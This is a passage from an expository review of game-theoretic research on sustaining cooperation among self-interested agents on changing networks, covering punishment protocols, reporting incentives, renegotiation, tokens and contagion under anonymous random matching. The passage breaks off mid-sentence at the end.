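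Halpern and Vilaça show that following this protocol is a Nash equilibrium if f + 1 < n and the distribution of crashes meets two conditions. One is that the distribution is uniform, so the probability of a pattern of crashes does not depend on which agents are involved. Uniformity allows crashes to be correlated, but it fails if everyone knows that one machine is less reliable than the others.

The distribution must also support reachability. Roughly, if A has just heard from B, then B's information must be likely to reach some surviving agent without A's help, so that A can't safely suppress or lie about it. In Vilaça's version, the chance that the information fails to get through can be at most 1/(2M), where M is the number of agents that A does not know to have crashed. With ten such agents, the limit is 5%.

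The threat to abort may still not be credible, since aborting also hurts the agent that does it. If that agent thought the others had noticed nothing, it would rather carry on and let them agree. Vilaça makes the threat credible by having an agent that detects a deviation believe that the deviator has also aborted, so that agreement is already lost and aborting does no further harm. These beliefs are consistent if mistakes that include aborting are far more likely than other mistakes. However, an agent that lies to get its preferred value has no reason to abort, so the threat relies on the others wrongly believing that it has.

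The equilibrium covers crashes, after which an agent sends nothing more, but not lost messages, where the sender carries on as normal and may not know about the loss. Vilaça expects that case to be even harder.

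## Several possible punishers: one punishment for each defection

Sending garbage avoids the problems with silence, but punishers still have to coordinate. If several agents hear about a defection and each punishes it, the defector is punished several times for one offence. Extra punishment normally makes defecting less attractive, but Vilaça shows that it can undermine deterrence here, because an agent that keeps defecting may already face so many punishments that further defections can't add any more.

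### How many punishments a defection needs

The problem concerns single-step meetings and symmetric, bounded protocols. As in the five-agent example, the protocol must work for every β above 1.

An agent saves 1 by withholding a message and loses β each time it receives garbage. Suppose a defection gives A a 90% chance of being punished once later. If β is 1.05, A's expected loss is at most 0.945, so A gains by defecting, however patient it is. The same is true for any probability below 1 if β is close enough to 1. Each defection must therefore raise the expected number of later punishments by at least one.

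Suppose A has two neighbours in every round and always withholds from both. It then defects twice per round and can receive at most two garbage messages per round. With exactly one punishment for each defection, the number of punishments A has yet to receive stays constant. If two defections added three punishments, that number would grow by one per round.

A bounded protocol limits how many punishments A can have pending. If cooperation has to return within five rounds, A has only ten meetings in that time, so it cannot be punished eleven times. Eventually A can defect again without adding a full punishment to those it already expects, and when β is close to 1, it then gains by defecting.

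Vilaça and Rodrigues note that protocols that punish with silence do not have this problem. An agent that must stay silent during its punishment has no message to withhold, so it cannot defect again and incur more punishment. In protocols that punish with garbage, the punished agent still has to send its own message each time and can defect again.

### Three networks that punishers cannot tell apart

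Agents may be unable to avoid the extra punishments. In an example of Vilaça's, A, B and C know only who their own neighbours are, and the network is P, Q or R:

| Round | Network P | Network Q | Network R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–B | A–B | A–B |
| 2 | B–C | B–C | B–C |
| 3 | A–B | A–C | B–A–C |

Suppose that A withholds from B in round 1 and that any punishment has to come by round 3. On network P, only B meets A in round 3, so B has to punish A for certain. On network Q, only C meets A in round 3, so C has to punish A for certain, and B has to tell C in round 2 about the defection. B does not yet know in round 2 which network it is on, so it tells C whichever network it is on.

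In round 3, B sees the same things on network R as on P, and C sees the same things on R as on Q. So both punish A on R, and A gets two punishments for one defection.

B and C could instead each punish with probability one half, averaging one punishment on R. But on P and Q, A would then face only half a punishment on average, which deters it only if β is at least 2. A designer who knew that β was well above 2 could use this rule with patient agents, but the protocol also has to work when exchanges are barely worthwhile.

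### Why the debt grows without limit

One double punishment does no lasting damage, but a protocol fails if they keep occurring. Vilaça's proof extends the example to a round in which A has any number k of neighbours. Call the real network G. Suppose that A's possible punishers on G form two groups, which may overlap. Agents in one group cannot tell G from another allowed network, G₁, on which they are the only possible punishers. Agents in the other group cannot tell G from G₂, on which they are the only ones. Suppose also that the groups have fewer than k members in common. (Strictly, the groups consist of meetings, so an agent that meets A twice counts twice.) The proof then goes like this:

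1. If A withholds from all k neighbours on G₁, this must add at least k expected punishments, all of them from the first group. The same goes for G₂ and the second group.
2. On G, each agent punishes with the same probability as on the network it cannot tell from G. Adding up the two groups' punishments gives at least 2k, but this counts the shared members twice.
3. The shared members add at most k − 1 punishments. So on G, A's defections add at least 2k − (k − 1), or k + 1.
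4. A can receive at most k garbage messages in the round in which it defects, so the number it still owes can rise by one.
5. In every other round, A's new defections add at least as many punishments as it can receive, so the number need not fall.

If such rounds keep occurring, A can eventually owe more punishments than it has meetings before the time limit. In the three-agent example, k is 1 and the groups are B alone and C alone, so one defection adds 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 punishments.

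Vilaça calls such a round indistinguishable. A set of allowed networks satisfies eventual distinguishability if, for some time limit on punishments, there is a round after which no agent has an indistinguishable round on any allowed network. The condition allows indistinguishable rounds before then because they can add only a limited number of punishments. If a set does not satisfy the condition, no symmetric and bounded protocol enforces accountability for every β above 1.

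The two groups of punishers include agents who could hear only about A's later defections, because those agents can take over a punishment. Vilaça and Rodrigues give an example in which A meets B in one round and C in the next. Later, A meets D, who could have heard about both exchanges, and E and F, who could have heard only about the exchange with C. Suppose D punishes A if A withheld only from B, and E and F punish A instead if it withheld from C. If A withholds from both B and C, it therefore gets two punishments, as it should, even though E and F don't know about the exchange with B.

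Vilaça and Rodrigues prove that a weaker condition, frequent distinguishability, is still necessary for symmetric protocols when punishments have no time limit. This condition allows indistinguishable rounds to keep occurring forever, provided that every allowed network also has arbitrarily long stretches without them.

Such stretches matter because discounting makes very distant punishments almost worthless, so A's debt within any fixed period can shrink slightly in ordinary rounds. Let ε be the most it can shrink in one ordinary round. An indistinguishable round adds at least 1 − 2ε to the debt. If ε is 0.01 and one round in every 50 is indistinguishable, the debt grows by at least 0.98 − 0.49, or 0.49, every 50 rounds. A long enough period makes ε as small as necessary, so the debt grows without limit whenever the gaps between indistinguishable rounds have a fixed maximum.

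### Sharing one punishment among several agents

B and C would punish correctly on network R if they knew how many neighbours A had in round 3. Each could punish for certain if A had one neighbour and with probability one half if A had two. A's expected number of punishments would then be one on all three networks. On R, A would get two punishments a quarter of the time and none a quarter of the time, but only the average matters to an agent that maximises its expected payoff.

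Knowing the number of neighbours is not enough if the punishers meet A at different times. Suppose C meets A in round 4 instead of round 3 on Q and R. B has to punish A in round 3 in case the network is P, and C has to punish A in round 4 in case the network is Q. On R, B could tell C that it has already punished A, but only if the message can reach C before round 4.

Vilaça therefore assumes that agents know how many neighbours each of their neighbours has before they send anything. He also assumes that each round's network is 2-connected, so it stays connected if A is removed. If A has defected and only some of the other agents know, at least one who knows must therefore meet one who doesn't in each round. The news reaches at least one more agent per round and everyone within n − 2 rounds.

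Benso and Renault and Tomala found that folk theorems on fixed networks also depend on 2-connectedness. Vilaça's condition lets all the links change from one round to the next, but each round's network must be 2-connected by itself.

### A running count of punishments

In Vilaça's protocol, agents keep a shared count of the pending punishments for each agent. They attach this count to every message, along with reports on the last n rounds that show who met whom and who withheld.

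A defection in round t leads to punishments only in rounds t + n, t + 2n and so on. This gives news of the defection time to spread, so all the agents other than A have the same information about round t when they punish A. Defections in round t + 1 have a separate count, which applies in rounds t + 1 + n, t + 1 + 2n and so on.

Suppose that x punishments are pending for A when it has d neighbours. Each neighbour sends garbage with probability x/d, or for certain if x is greater than d. The expected number of punishments is therefore x or d, whichever is smaller. If A withholds from y neighbours in the same round, the count for the next cycle becomes

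max(0, x − d) + y.

For example, suppose there are five agents and A withholds from three neighbours in round 1. If it then follows the protocol and has two neighbours in round 6 and four in round 11, its punishments are as follows:

| Round | Pending punishments | A's neighbours | Chance that each sends garbage | Expected punishments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 11 | 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
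| 16 | 0 | any number | 0 | 0 |

A receives three punishments on average for its three defections. There is about a 32% chance that nobody punishes A in round 11, but the count still falls to zero afterwards because the agents deduct what they could have delivered without checking how much garbage A received. With β = 2, A saves 3 in round 1, then loses 4 in round 6 and an average of 2 in round 11. This deters A if 4δ⁵ + 2δ¹⁰ ≥ 3, which requires δ to be at least about 0.897.

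The count also stays bounded if A never stops defecting. Suppose A always withholds from all d of its neighbours. If it owes at least d punishments, it receives d and incurs d new ones, so the count does not change. If it owes fewer than d, the count becomes d. The count never exceeds n − 1, because A has at most n − 1 neighbours.

In Vilaça and Rodrigues's paper, an agent that withholds from even one neighbour is punished once for each neighbour it has. This also deters defection, but it gives an agent that is going to withhold from one neighbour an incentive to withhold from all of them. The thesis removes this incentive by counting each defection separately.

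### How patient the agents have to be

If A withholds from y neighbours, it saves at most y and later receives y extra punishments. Vilaça shows that they all arrive within n² rounds, because A owes at most n − 1 punishments and each cycle of n rounds clears at least one. A's loss is therefore at least δ^(n²) × yβ, and defection does not pay if

δ^(n²) × β ≥ 1.

With β = 2, δ must be at least about 0.973 for five agents and 0.993 for ten.

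These figures are higher than necessary. In a 2-connected network of three or more agents, every agent has at least two neighbours, since removing an agent's only neighbour would cut it off. Each cycle therefore clears at least two punishments, or the last one if only one remains. Five agents need at most two cycles, or 10 rounds, compared with Vilaça's bound of 25. Ten agents need at most five cycles, or 50 rounds, compared with his bound of 100.

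| Agents | β | Minimum δ from Vilaça's bound | Minimum δ with at least two neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.973 | 0.933 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.986 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.996 | 0.991 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The protocol with penances required β to exceed 61 in an example with ten agents. Here any β above 1 is enough, and a meeting needs only one step. However, the network has to be much better connected, since timely punishments can hold even if most agents meet nobody in most rounds.

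### Lying about the number of neighbours

If every agent has the same number of neighbours, agents know how many the others have. Vilaça says that the overlays in which Li and colleagues tested their streaming systems meet this condition, and he presents his theorem as a generalisation of their experimental results. However, *BAR Gossip*, one of these systems, does not rely on punishment at later meetings, so the theorem shows another way to sustain cooperation in such an overlay and does not explain why *BAR Gossip* succeeded.

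In other systems, agents would have to ask their neighbours how many neighbours they have, and an agent that expects punishment has a reason to exaggerate the number. Suppose there are ten agents, and A has two neighbours and is due two punishments. If A tells the truth, both neighbours send it garbage. If it claims to have nine neighbours, each sends garbage with probability 2/9. With β = 1.1, A gains about 0.86 per neighbour by lying.

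The other agents can detect this lie later by comparing the number A gave with reports of whom it met. With one extra punishment for each neighbour it lied to, A would lose 1.1 per neighbour, enough to deter the lie by itself if A is patient. But A could also withhold its value, which would raise its gain to about 1.86 per neighbour.

Giving A two punishments per neighbour, one for lying and one for withholding, would bring back the original problem. With two neighbours, A could incur four punishments in a round and receive only two, so its debt could grow without limit.

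In Vilaça's solution, agents again send their encrypted values in step 1 and the keys in step 3. In step 2 they say how many neighbours they have, and they punish a partner by sending a useless key. An agent that lies can then withhold only the key. If sending the key lowers A's payoff by 0.001, A gains about 0.86 per neighbour by lying and withholding, which is less than the 1.1 it loses from one punishment.

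More generally, Vilaça finds that lying gains an agent at most β(n − 2)/(n − 1) per neighbour. One punishment can therefore outweigh the gain from both offences if the key costs less than β/(n − 1). For ten agents with β = 1.1, the limit is about 0.12. The agents must also be more patient, because the punishment exceeds the gain by less than before. With ten agents, β = 2 and a key that costs 0.001, Vilaça's bound on δ rises from 0.993 to about 0.999.

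### The cost of keeping everyone informed

Each message in the protocol needs room for a report on every pair of agents in each of the last n rounds, so message size grows roughly with n³. The longest delay before a punishment grows with n².

Ten agents need about 900 reports per message and a hundred need about 990,000, counting each direction within a pair separately. Each report has three possible values (the two did not meet, the message arrived, or the sender withheld it), so it fits in two bits. The reports take up about 225 bytes for ten agents and nearly 250,000 bytes for a hundred.

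If the value is 32,000 bytes, the full message for a hundred agents is almost nine times as large. The added size also affects incentives, because β is the benefit of a message relative to the cost of the whole exchange, including the reports. If costs are proportional to size, the value must be worth almost nine times what it would cost to send alone.

Agents can send much less if news about each of them needs to travel only a short distance. Vilaça considers networks where information from an agent's neighbours in one round always reaches all of that agent's neighbours ρ rounds later, and where information from at most c agents can reach any one agent within ρ rounds. Every agent must also have at least one neighbour at all times. Punishments can then run in cycles of ρ rounds instead of n, and agents forward information only about nearby agents. Message size grows with ρc² and the longest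 delay with ρc.

For a hundred agents with ρ = 5 and c = 10, n³ is a million while ρc² is 500. The bound on the delay falls from 10,000 rounds to 50. With β = 2, this reduces the required δ from about 0.9999 to 0.986.

Vilaça suggests that small-world networks, such as social networks, have these properties because an agent's neighbours are often neighbours of each other. This clustering helps news about A reach the agents A will meet next. But small-world networks also have shortcuts between distant groups, which may let information from many more than c agents arrive within ρ rounds. Even a highly clustered network may therefore not allow small messages.

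Smaller messages also create a new way to avoid punishment. All messages have to be the same size, since agents would otherwise save effort by forwarding as little as possible. If a message can't hold every report, a defector can flood the network with invented reports so that other agents discard the true reports about the defector. Vilaça and Rodrigues prevent this by having agents sign the reports they issue, so that nobody can invent reports in another agent's name. This requires that agents can't forge signatures.

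### Between the necessary and the sufficient conditions

For symmetric and bounded protocols, eventual distinguishability is necessary, and it is sufficient for the network to be 2-connected with known numbers of neighbours. Vilaça leaves open what happens on networks that meet only eventual distinguishability.

Some of these networks do allow cooperation. If any two agents that meet will meet again within ρ rounds, the victim of a defection can punish the defector without help, by sending garbage once at their next meeting. Each defection then leads to exactly one punishment, and an agent gains nothing by defecting if δ^ρ × β is at least 1. No agent needs to know how many neighbours the defector has or hear from a third party. This works, for example, on a fixed line of agents, which is not 2-connected in any round.

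Cases are harder when victims depend on others to punish for them and the network sometimes splits into separate parts. The punishers might have enough information to avoid double punishments in the long run, but they might not always have it in time to share out each punishment as Vilaça's protocol requires.

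## Why agents would report defections and carry out punishments

A defection goes unpunished if the victim doesn't report it or the punisher doesn't act, so an equilibrium protocol must leave no agent worse off for reporting or punishing.

### Honest reports that rest on indifference

In Vilaça's two protocols for changing networks, agents lose nothing by reporting defections or punishing them. Reports take up the same space in a message whatever their content, so leaving one out doesn't make the message smaller. Agents punish by sending garbage in place of a value, which is no larger to send, or by demanding penances, which do the agent receiving them no harm. Agents ignore anything a neighbour reports about its own conduct, so a defector cannot hide a defection with a false report.

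These rules don't prevent false accusations. In the earlier example of penances, there are ten agents, and each penance lowers the sender's payoff by 1.2. If A falsely tells C that B withheld a value, B has to send C ten penances when they meet. This lowers B's payoff by 12 and leaves A's unchanged.

Vilaça's proofs are consistent with this. They group deviations by the number of neighbours that fail to receive a valid message (one in the correct format). A correctly formatted lie leaves that number at zero, and for this case the proofs show only that the deviator does not gain. The deviator does not lose either, because its later punishments depend on other agents' reports about it, which its lies cannot change. In one proof, agents never make up accusations, but this describes the other agents, who are following the protocol, and gives a would-be liar no reason to be honest.

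So A is willing to tell the truth, but it would lie if harming B brought it any small outside benefit, for example because B is a commercial rival. In the protocol that punishes with garbage, agents seem to be indifferent even about whether to cooperate. An agent that sends garbage to an innocent neighbour has still sent a message in the correct format, so nobody records a defection. If fetching the real value took any effort, the agent would do better to send garbage every time.

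This protocol has neighbours punish with probabilities such as one quarter. They are willing to randomise only if they are indifferent between punishing and not punishing.

On fixed networks, protocols can deter lies by comparing two witnesses' reports, as Laclau's does. A defection over a private link has no second witness. If the group punished both agents whenever A accused B and B denied it, A would lose by reporting a real defection, so A would keep quiet.

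Vilaça adds signatures to keep agents from inventing reports in each other's names, but signatures do not solve this problem. A can still sign a false statement that B sent nothing. B could refute it with a receipt signed by A, but A may not have issued one. Signatures also do not make A report a defection it would rather hide.

### Why a victim might hide a defection

In Vilaça's model, an agent always saves 1 by withholding, whatever it knows about others. In Ali and Miller's *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (2016), partners choose how much to put at stake, which can give a victim a reason to hide a defection against it.

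Their example has three agents, A, B and C, and each pair meets at random times. At a meeting, each partner chooses an effort a, which costs that partner a² and gives the other a + a². If both choose the same effort, each gains a. If one makes no effort while the other still chooses a, the defector gets a + a², which is a² more than it would get by cooperating. As a increases, this temptation grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Nobody else sees the meeting. Agents can conceal evidence about past meetings but cannot fabricate it.

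Suppose each pair meets once a month on average, and all future meetings with one partner are together worth two meetings today. If only the wronged partner stops cooperating after a defection, a defector at effort level a gains a² and loses 2a, so agents can sustain an effort of up to 2. If everyone automatically heard about every defection and excluded the defector for good, the defector would lose 4a, and effort could rise to 4.

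When agents have to spread the news themselves, B can defect against A, and may then reach C before A does and defect again. Even if A reliably warns C, this lowers the maximum effort to about 2.57.

But suppose that everyone normally chooses 2.57 and B has just defected against A. If A now meets C, who hasn't heard about it, A would not warn C.

- **A tells C.** Both exclude B for good. A and C now have only each other to lose, so they can sustain an effort of only 2. A gets 2 today and 4 from later meetings, or 6 in all.
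- **A hides the defection.** C makes an effort of 2.57 as usual and A makes none. A gets about 9.18 today and nothing afterwards.

A therefore hides the defection and exploits C. A does not mind punishing B or having C do so, but once B is no longer its partner, A has less to lose by cheating C, and it would rather C did not know this. Telling the truth is worthwhile for A only if the normal effort is 2 or less, a level the pairs could sustain without reports.

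Ali and Miller prove that, for any number of agents, permanent exclusion gives no agent a higher payoff than separate threats within each pair. They consider an agent that meets its one remaining partner just after all its other partners have defected against it. If the agent reports those defections, the two can sustain only as much cooperation as any pair could sustain alone. If the partner would have put more at stake without the report, the agent gains by hiding the defections and then defecting itself. The result is exact when meetings can happen at any moment. Ali and Miller's *Ostracism and Forgiveness Online Appendix* (2016) shows that permanent exclusion can do better when agents meet in separate rounds, but the advantage disappears as the rounds get shorter.

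Rewarding A for its report has a limited effect because the reward has to come from A's relationship with C. With B gone, that relationship can support only what A and C could sustain by themselves. The appendix shows that, in symmetric relationships, no agent can earn more from a partner than in the best equilibrium available to the two alone.

A public record of meetings would help more. If C knows that A has met B, and A produces no evidence of what happened, C can infer that A is hiding something. Ali and Miller describe a system where partners sign and time-stamp a notice before each meeting and send it to a public repository. Permanent exclusion then works if agents can also verify what happened at the meeting. If they can verify only its time, two signatures on the same account do not prove that it is true, because A and B would both rather testify that they cooperated, B to escape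 punishment and A to exploit C.

The problem also depends on both partners being tempted to defect. In a later paper, *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, Ali and Miller (2022) find that if only one side of a trade is tempted, the need for honest reports does not limit how much the two sides can trade. They see large gains from arranging trades so that only one side is tempted, for instance by having one side move first.

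Vilaça's protocols avoid the problem because they never exclude anyone. A defector continues to exchange messages, pass on reports and punish others, so its victim has as much to lose as before.

### Letting defectors return

Exclusion can also work if it is temporary. In Ali and Miller's scheme, each agent has a public signal that goes off at random times, and the others readmit an excluded agent when its signal goes off. If A knows that an excluded agent B will return, A has something to lose by cheating C, because A may still be excluded when B comes back.

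The signals have to be independent, because if everyone returned at the same moment, A would miss nothing by being excluded alongside B. The appendix proves that in that case the scheme would be no better than separate threats.

Ali and Miller prove that temporary exclusion beats permanent exclusion if r < 2λ(n − 3), where r is the discount rate, λ is how often each pair meets and n is the number of agents. This condition requires at least four agents. In the monthly example, r is 0.5 and λ is 1, so four are enough.

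The improvement can be very small. For four agents with these values, the formulas in the appendix give a maximum effort of about 2.05, compared with 2 for separate threats and 6 if all news spread automatically. To reach 2.05, the group has to exclude a defector for about 22 months on average.

Letting defectors return after they make amends works much better. For three agents, the appendix describes an equilibrium where a defector can redeem itself by making an effort while its partner makes none. The effort required is large enough to cancel what the defector gains by being readmitted. A now expects to cooperate with B again, so telling C the truth is worth at least 11.8 to A, even without counting any benefit from B's effort. Hiding the defection and cheating C is still worth only 9.18.

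| Arrangement among three agents | Highest effort |
|---|---|
| Separate threats within each pair | 2 |
| Permanent exclusion, all news spreads automatically | 4 |
| Permanent exclusion, agents choose what to reveal | 2 |
| Return after a redemption payment | 2.57 |

Ali and Miller find it hard to extend this arrangement to four or more agents, because agents then lack common knowledge of who is guilty.

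### When punishment spreads to innocent agents

Under some protocols, a single defection ends cooperation among innocent agents too. Lippert and Spagnolo (2004) show in *Networks of Relations* that such protocols also remove the incentive to pass on news of the defection.

They study networks where one partner may value a relationship much more than the other. For example, suppose that A, B and C form a ring. Over the long run, each would gain 1 by defecting against the next (A against B, B against C, and C against A), and the partner it defects against would lose 3. No pair can sustain cooperation alone, but the ring can if a defector's other partner punishes it. If A defects against B and C then stops cooperating with A, A gains 1 and loses 3.

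Without the link between A and C, A has nothing to lose and defects against B. B then gets nothing from A and has no reason to cooperate with C. Lippert and Spagnolo compare this to how cooperation unravels when players know which round is last.

In the ring, the punishment has to get from B to C. If the protocol ends all cooperation for good after any defection, warning C can't save B's relationship with C, so B does better to defect before C finds out. Lippert and Spagnolo prove that agents never pass on news under such a protocol. The published version, *Networks of relations and Word-of-Mouth Communication* (Lippert and Spagnolo, 2011), concludes that spreading defection from agent to agent is a poor way to punish, because it stops agents from sharing information and so delays punishment.

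With more forgiving punishments, agents can report a defection in order to keep cooperating with everyone except the defector. This stops the punishment from spreading, because an agent that hears a report no longer has to give up on cooperating with the agent that sent it.

Forgiveness can also help when agents are reluctant to punish. Suppose B and C have a relationship that would survive without the rest of the ring. If B has to end it permanently to pass the punishment on to C, B may prefer to keep it, and A then goes unpunished. Lippert and Spagnolo find that a relationship that could survive on its own can prevent a larger and more valuable network from holding together, and that temporary punishments can overcome this.

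### Agreements to skip a punishment

Even if no single agent gains by sparing a defector, the defector and its punisher may both prefer to drop the punishment, which game theorists call renegotiation. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989) note in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* that when a group prefers not to shrink, expelling a defector also hurts those who stay, so the threat may not be credible. They still find that expulsion can promote cooperation, even in games with a known last round.

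Vilaça's protocols look vulnerable to renegotiation. If B owes C ten penances, skipping them saves B 12 and C loses nothing, since penances are useless to the recipient. Nobody else checks whether B sent them. Likewise, if C sent B the real value instead of garbage, B would gain β and C would lose nothing. B could offer C a small favour in return, which would leave both better off.

In *Social Capital and Social Quilts*, Jackson, Rodriguez-Barraquer and Tan (2012) look for networks where punishment neither spreads widely nor gives innocent agents a reason to renegotiate. According to a summary in Miller and Tan's draft paper *Seeking Relationship Support* (2018), they find that the best networks consist of small groups whose members are all linked to each other, with the groups joined like the nodes of a tree. Every link within a group of three or more is "supported", meaning that its two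 agents share a neighbour.

A triangle shows why support helps. Suppose that one pair meets at a time, everyone sees what happens, and withholding saves an agent 1. Future exchanges over each link are worth 0.6 to each partner, so an isolated link can't sustain cooperation. In a triangle, an agent that defected would lose both its links, worth 1.2 in total, so it cooperates.

If B defects against A anyway and their link ends for good, C cannot just agree to carry on with B, because B now has only one link left to lose, worth 0.6, and would defect against C too. The punishment therefore does not depend on C's willingness to punish B. The link between A and C fails for the same reason, but the failures don't spread further. If A belongs to another triangle with D and E, the links in that triangle still support each other.

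Jackson and colleagues assume that everyone sees every defection. Miller and Tan drop this assumption and let agents choose their effort, as in Ali and Miller's model. They propose "multilateral restitution", in which a defector stays in the network and works for its neighbours on poor terms. At each meeting the defector must move first, making enough effort to give its partner the usual payoff. The partner then makes just enough effort to compensate the defector for its effort.

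For example, suppose that an effort of x lowers an agent's own payoff by x² and raises its partner's by x + x², and that A normally gets 2 from a meeting with B. After defecting, B makes an effort of 1.2, which lowers its own payoff by 1.44 and raises A's by 2.64. A responds with an effort of 0.8, which lowers its own payoff by 0.64 and raises B's by 1.44. A ends up with its usual 2 and B with 0. If B refused to work, A would do nothing in return and B would still get 0, so B has no reason to refuse.

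This prevents the punishment from spreading. A and C each expect the same payoffs as before, including from B, so neither has less to lose by cheating the other. A victim in this position also has no reason to hide the defection. B would like to renegotiate a return to normal terms, but A gets 2 either way and is willing to refuse. Unlike a penance, B's work benefits the agent that receives it, so that agent would lose by excusing B from it.

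Agents can follow this protocol knowing only their own neighbours and how those neighbours are linked to each other. This matters because people often know little about the rest of their network. Miller and Tan cite a survey of villages in Karnataka, India, where 46% of respondents could not guess whether two given people had a relationship. Those who did guess were right only a third of the time.

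A pair can sustain more effort if the two have a common neighbour, but a second common neighbour adds nothing. Miller and Tan suggest that this helps explain why most pairs of friends in real social networks have a friend in common, although two friends of the same person often don't know each other.

### Tokens in place of accusations

Restitution improves on separate threats only if the network contains a triangle. On a line A–B–C, B can still hide from C that it has cheated A. Wolitzky (2015), in *Communication with tokens in repeated games on networks*, gives agents identical-looking tokens that have no use except to be passed to neighbours.

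In the simplest case, A starts with tokens and B has none. A gives B a token when B has behaved well, and B must pass it on to C to avoid punishment. If B cheats A, it gets no token to give C. B can lie in words, but it cannot hand over more tokens than it has, and holding some back would only make it look worse. B therefore has an incentive to deliver the tokens as evidence, whereas it would suppress an accusation against itself.

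A could still refuse B a token that B has earned. C would then know that something had gone wrong between A and B, but not who was to blame. Wolitzky deals with this by assuming that each pair has a mutual punishment that both sides are willing to carry out, such as withholding from each other in the exchange game. Agents can then punish over each link separately, without having to agree on a culprit.

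Wolitzky proves that tokens let agents on any connected network do as well as if everyone saw everything, without being more patient. If agents can only use words, the result again requires a 2-connected network. His general proof for tokens relies on long sequences of transfers to stop agents in the middle from misrepresenting what they know.

Agents must also know how many tokens everyone starts with. If C thought that B might have started with some, a token from B would prove nothing about how B had treated A. Tokens must be divisible too, so that agents can adjust the size of their transfers over time and never run out. Wolitzky notes that letters with unforgeable signatures would make the result easier to prove. On the line, B could give C a receipt signed by A instead of a token.

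## Random partners and anonymous agents

Tokens and accusations help only agents that can tell their partners apart. In a large online market, a victim may not know who cheated it and may never meet anyone who knows. It can still punish by treating its next partners worse, whoever they are.

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, and Kandori both study agents who meet at random each round and know only what happened in their own meetings. Both use contagion, where an agent that sees a defection withholds cooperation from everyone from then on.

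### Contagion in a group of four

Suppose A, B, C and D form two random pairs in each round, and β is 2. A withholds from B in round 1, so from round 2 on both A and B withhold. In round 2, A and B meet each other with probability 1/3, in which case C and D notice nothing. Otherwise A meets one of C and D while B meets the other, and from round 3 on all four withhold. If C and D have noticed nothing, the same chances apply in the next round.

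| Round | Chance that C and D still send | A's expected payoff | A's running total | Total if A had cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 3.33 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.44 | 3.78 | 3 |
| 4 | 1/9 | 0.15 | 3.93 | 4 |

A is ahead for three rounds and behind from the fourth. The threat deters A if the discount factor δ is at least about 0.69, compared with 0.5 for two agents who only meet each other.

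In a larger group the news takes longer to come back to A. At first the number of agents who withhold roughly doubles each round, so a group ten times as large gives A only three or four more rounds of easy gains. For β = 2, the patience needed to deter a first defection is roughly as follows (the last two figures assume that contagion spreads at its average pace):

| Agents | Minimum δ |
|---|---|
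| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 |

Wolitzky's survey *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022) gives the general rule that contagion deters defection if 1 − δ is small compared with 1/log N, where N is the number of agents.

A must be deterred, and B must also be willing to spread the defection. In round 2, B saves 1 by withholding. But if B meets C and sends, C stays unaware for another round, and B has a 1/3 chance of meeting C again in round 3 and getting C's message without sending its own. B meets C or D in round 2 with probability 2/3, so the delay is worth 2/3 × δβ/3 = 2δβ/9 on average.

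With β = 2 this is always less than the 1 that B saves, so B withholds. With β = 5 it exceeds 1 if δ is above 0.9. A victim that patient would rather keep the exchange going a little longer, so contagion is no longer a sequential equilibrium. B would withhold if it thought that C and D had also defected in round 1, but if slips are rare and independent, B must conclude that only A did.

### Forgiveness by a shared random signal

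Ellison solves this by making the punishment milder. A victim loses less by spreading a defection when more agents are already withholding cooperation. So if the punishment is just severe enough to stop an agent from starting a contagion, an agent that finds one already under way will prefer to spread it.

One way to do this is public randomisation. Everyone sees the same random number at the end of each round, and if it falls in a certain range, all agents forget the past and start sending again. If the chance of a restart is 10%, a loss one round away matters 90% as much as before, because a restart may cancel it.

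With four agents, β = 5 and δ = 0.95, contagion deters a first defection if the effective discount factor is at least 0.38, and victims spread the defection if the factor is at most 0.9. A 10% chance of a restart lowers the factor from 0.95 to about 0.86, which satisfies both conditions, as does any chance between about 6% and 60%.

Agents can also do without the signal by splitting the rounds into separate games, as in Nava and Piccione's protocol. With three games, the factor is 0.95³, again about 0.86.

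Restarts also limit the damage from mistakes. Under permanent contagion, one accidental defection eventually ends all cooperation. With restarts, each accident disrupts cooperation for only a limited number of rounds, so agents cooperate nearly all the time if accidents are rare enough across the whole group. If each agent slips in one round in a thousand, a group of four will have a slip about once every 250 rounds, and a group of a thousand will average one per round.

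Contagion is harder to arrange in games where punishing is not always the better action for the punisher. Suppose buyers and sellers meet at random and a seller delivers poor goods. Contagion requires the buyer to stop buying, but the buyer believes that only one seller has cheated. Its next seller will therefore probably deliver good products, so it would rather keep buying.

Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, deal with this by starting the game with a long trust-building phase. A defection during this phase sets off contagion only after the phase ends. An agent that sees a defection later can therefore believe that defection began long ago and that many others are about to stop trading too.

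*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching* (Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) goes much further and proves a full folk theorem that requires no records, communication or public randomisation. Agents in this setting can reward or punish particular individuals without recognising them. For example, the protocol might allow one agent to defect for a long block of rounds while all the others cooperate. If a second agent also defects, the others meet defectors about twice as often as expected, which they can detect if the block is long enough.

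### When some agents always defect

All these results assume that every agent is rational and follows the protocol whenever that is in its interest. Ellison warned that contagion would fail if even one "crazy" agent always defected. A restart would not help for long, since that agent would defect again in the next round.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) prove in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that no other protocol can solve this problem in a large anonymous group. Suppose each agent independently has a 1% chance of being committed to defection. If a rational agent A also withholds in every round, the others see exactly what they would see with one more committed defector. In a group of 10,000, 101 committed defectors are almost as likely as 100, so A's choice hardly changes what the others can expect to face. A can therefore earn nearly as much as a committed defector.

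A committed defector saves 1 in each round in which a rational agent sends. If rational agents sent often, A would do better to copy the defectors, so in equilibrium rational agents must withhold almost all the time.

The proof gives a limit on how often they can send:

[(1 + c)/c] × Δ.

Here c is the least by which a defector's payoff in a round exceeds a cooperator's, on a scale where all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In the exchange with β = 2 it is about 1/3. Δ measures how much one extra defector stands out, and when agents are committed independently it equals the probability of the likeliest number of committed defectors. With a 1% chance for each agent, the limits are:

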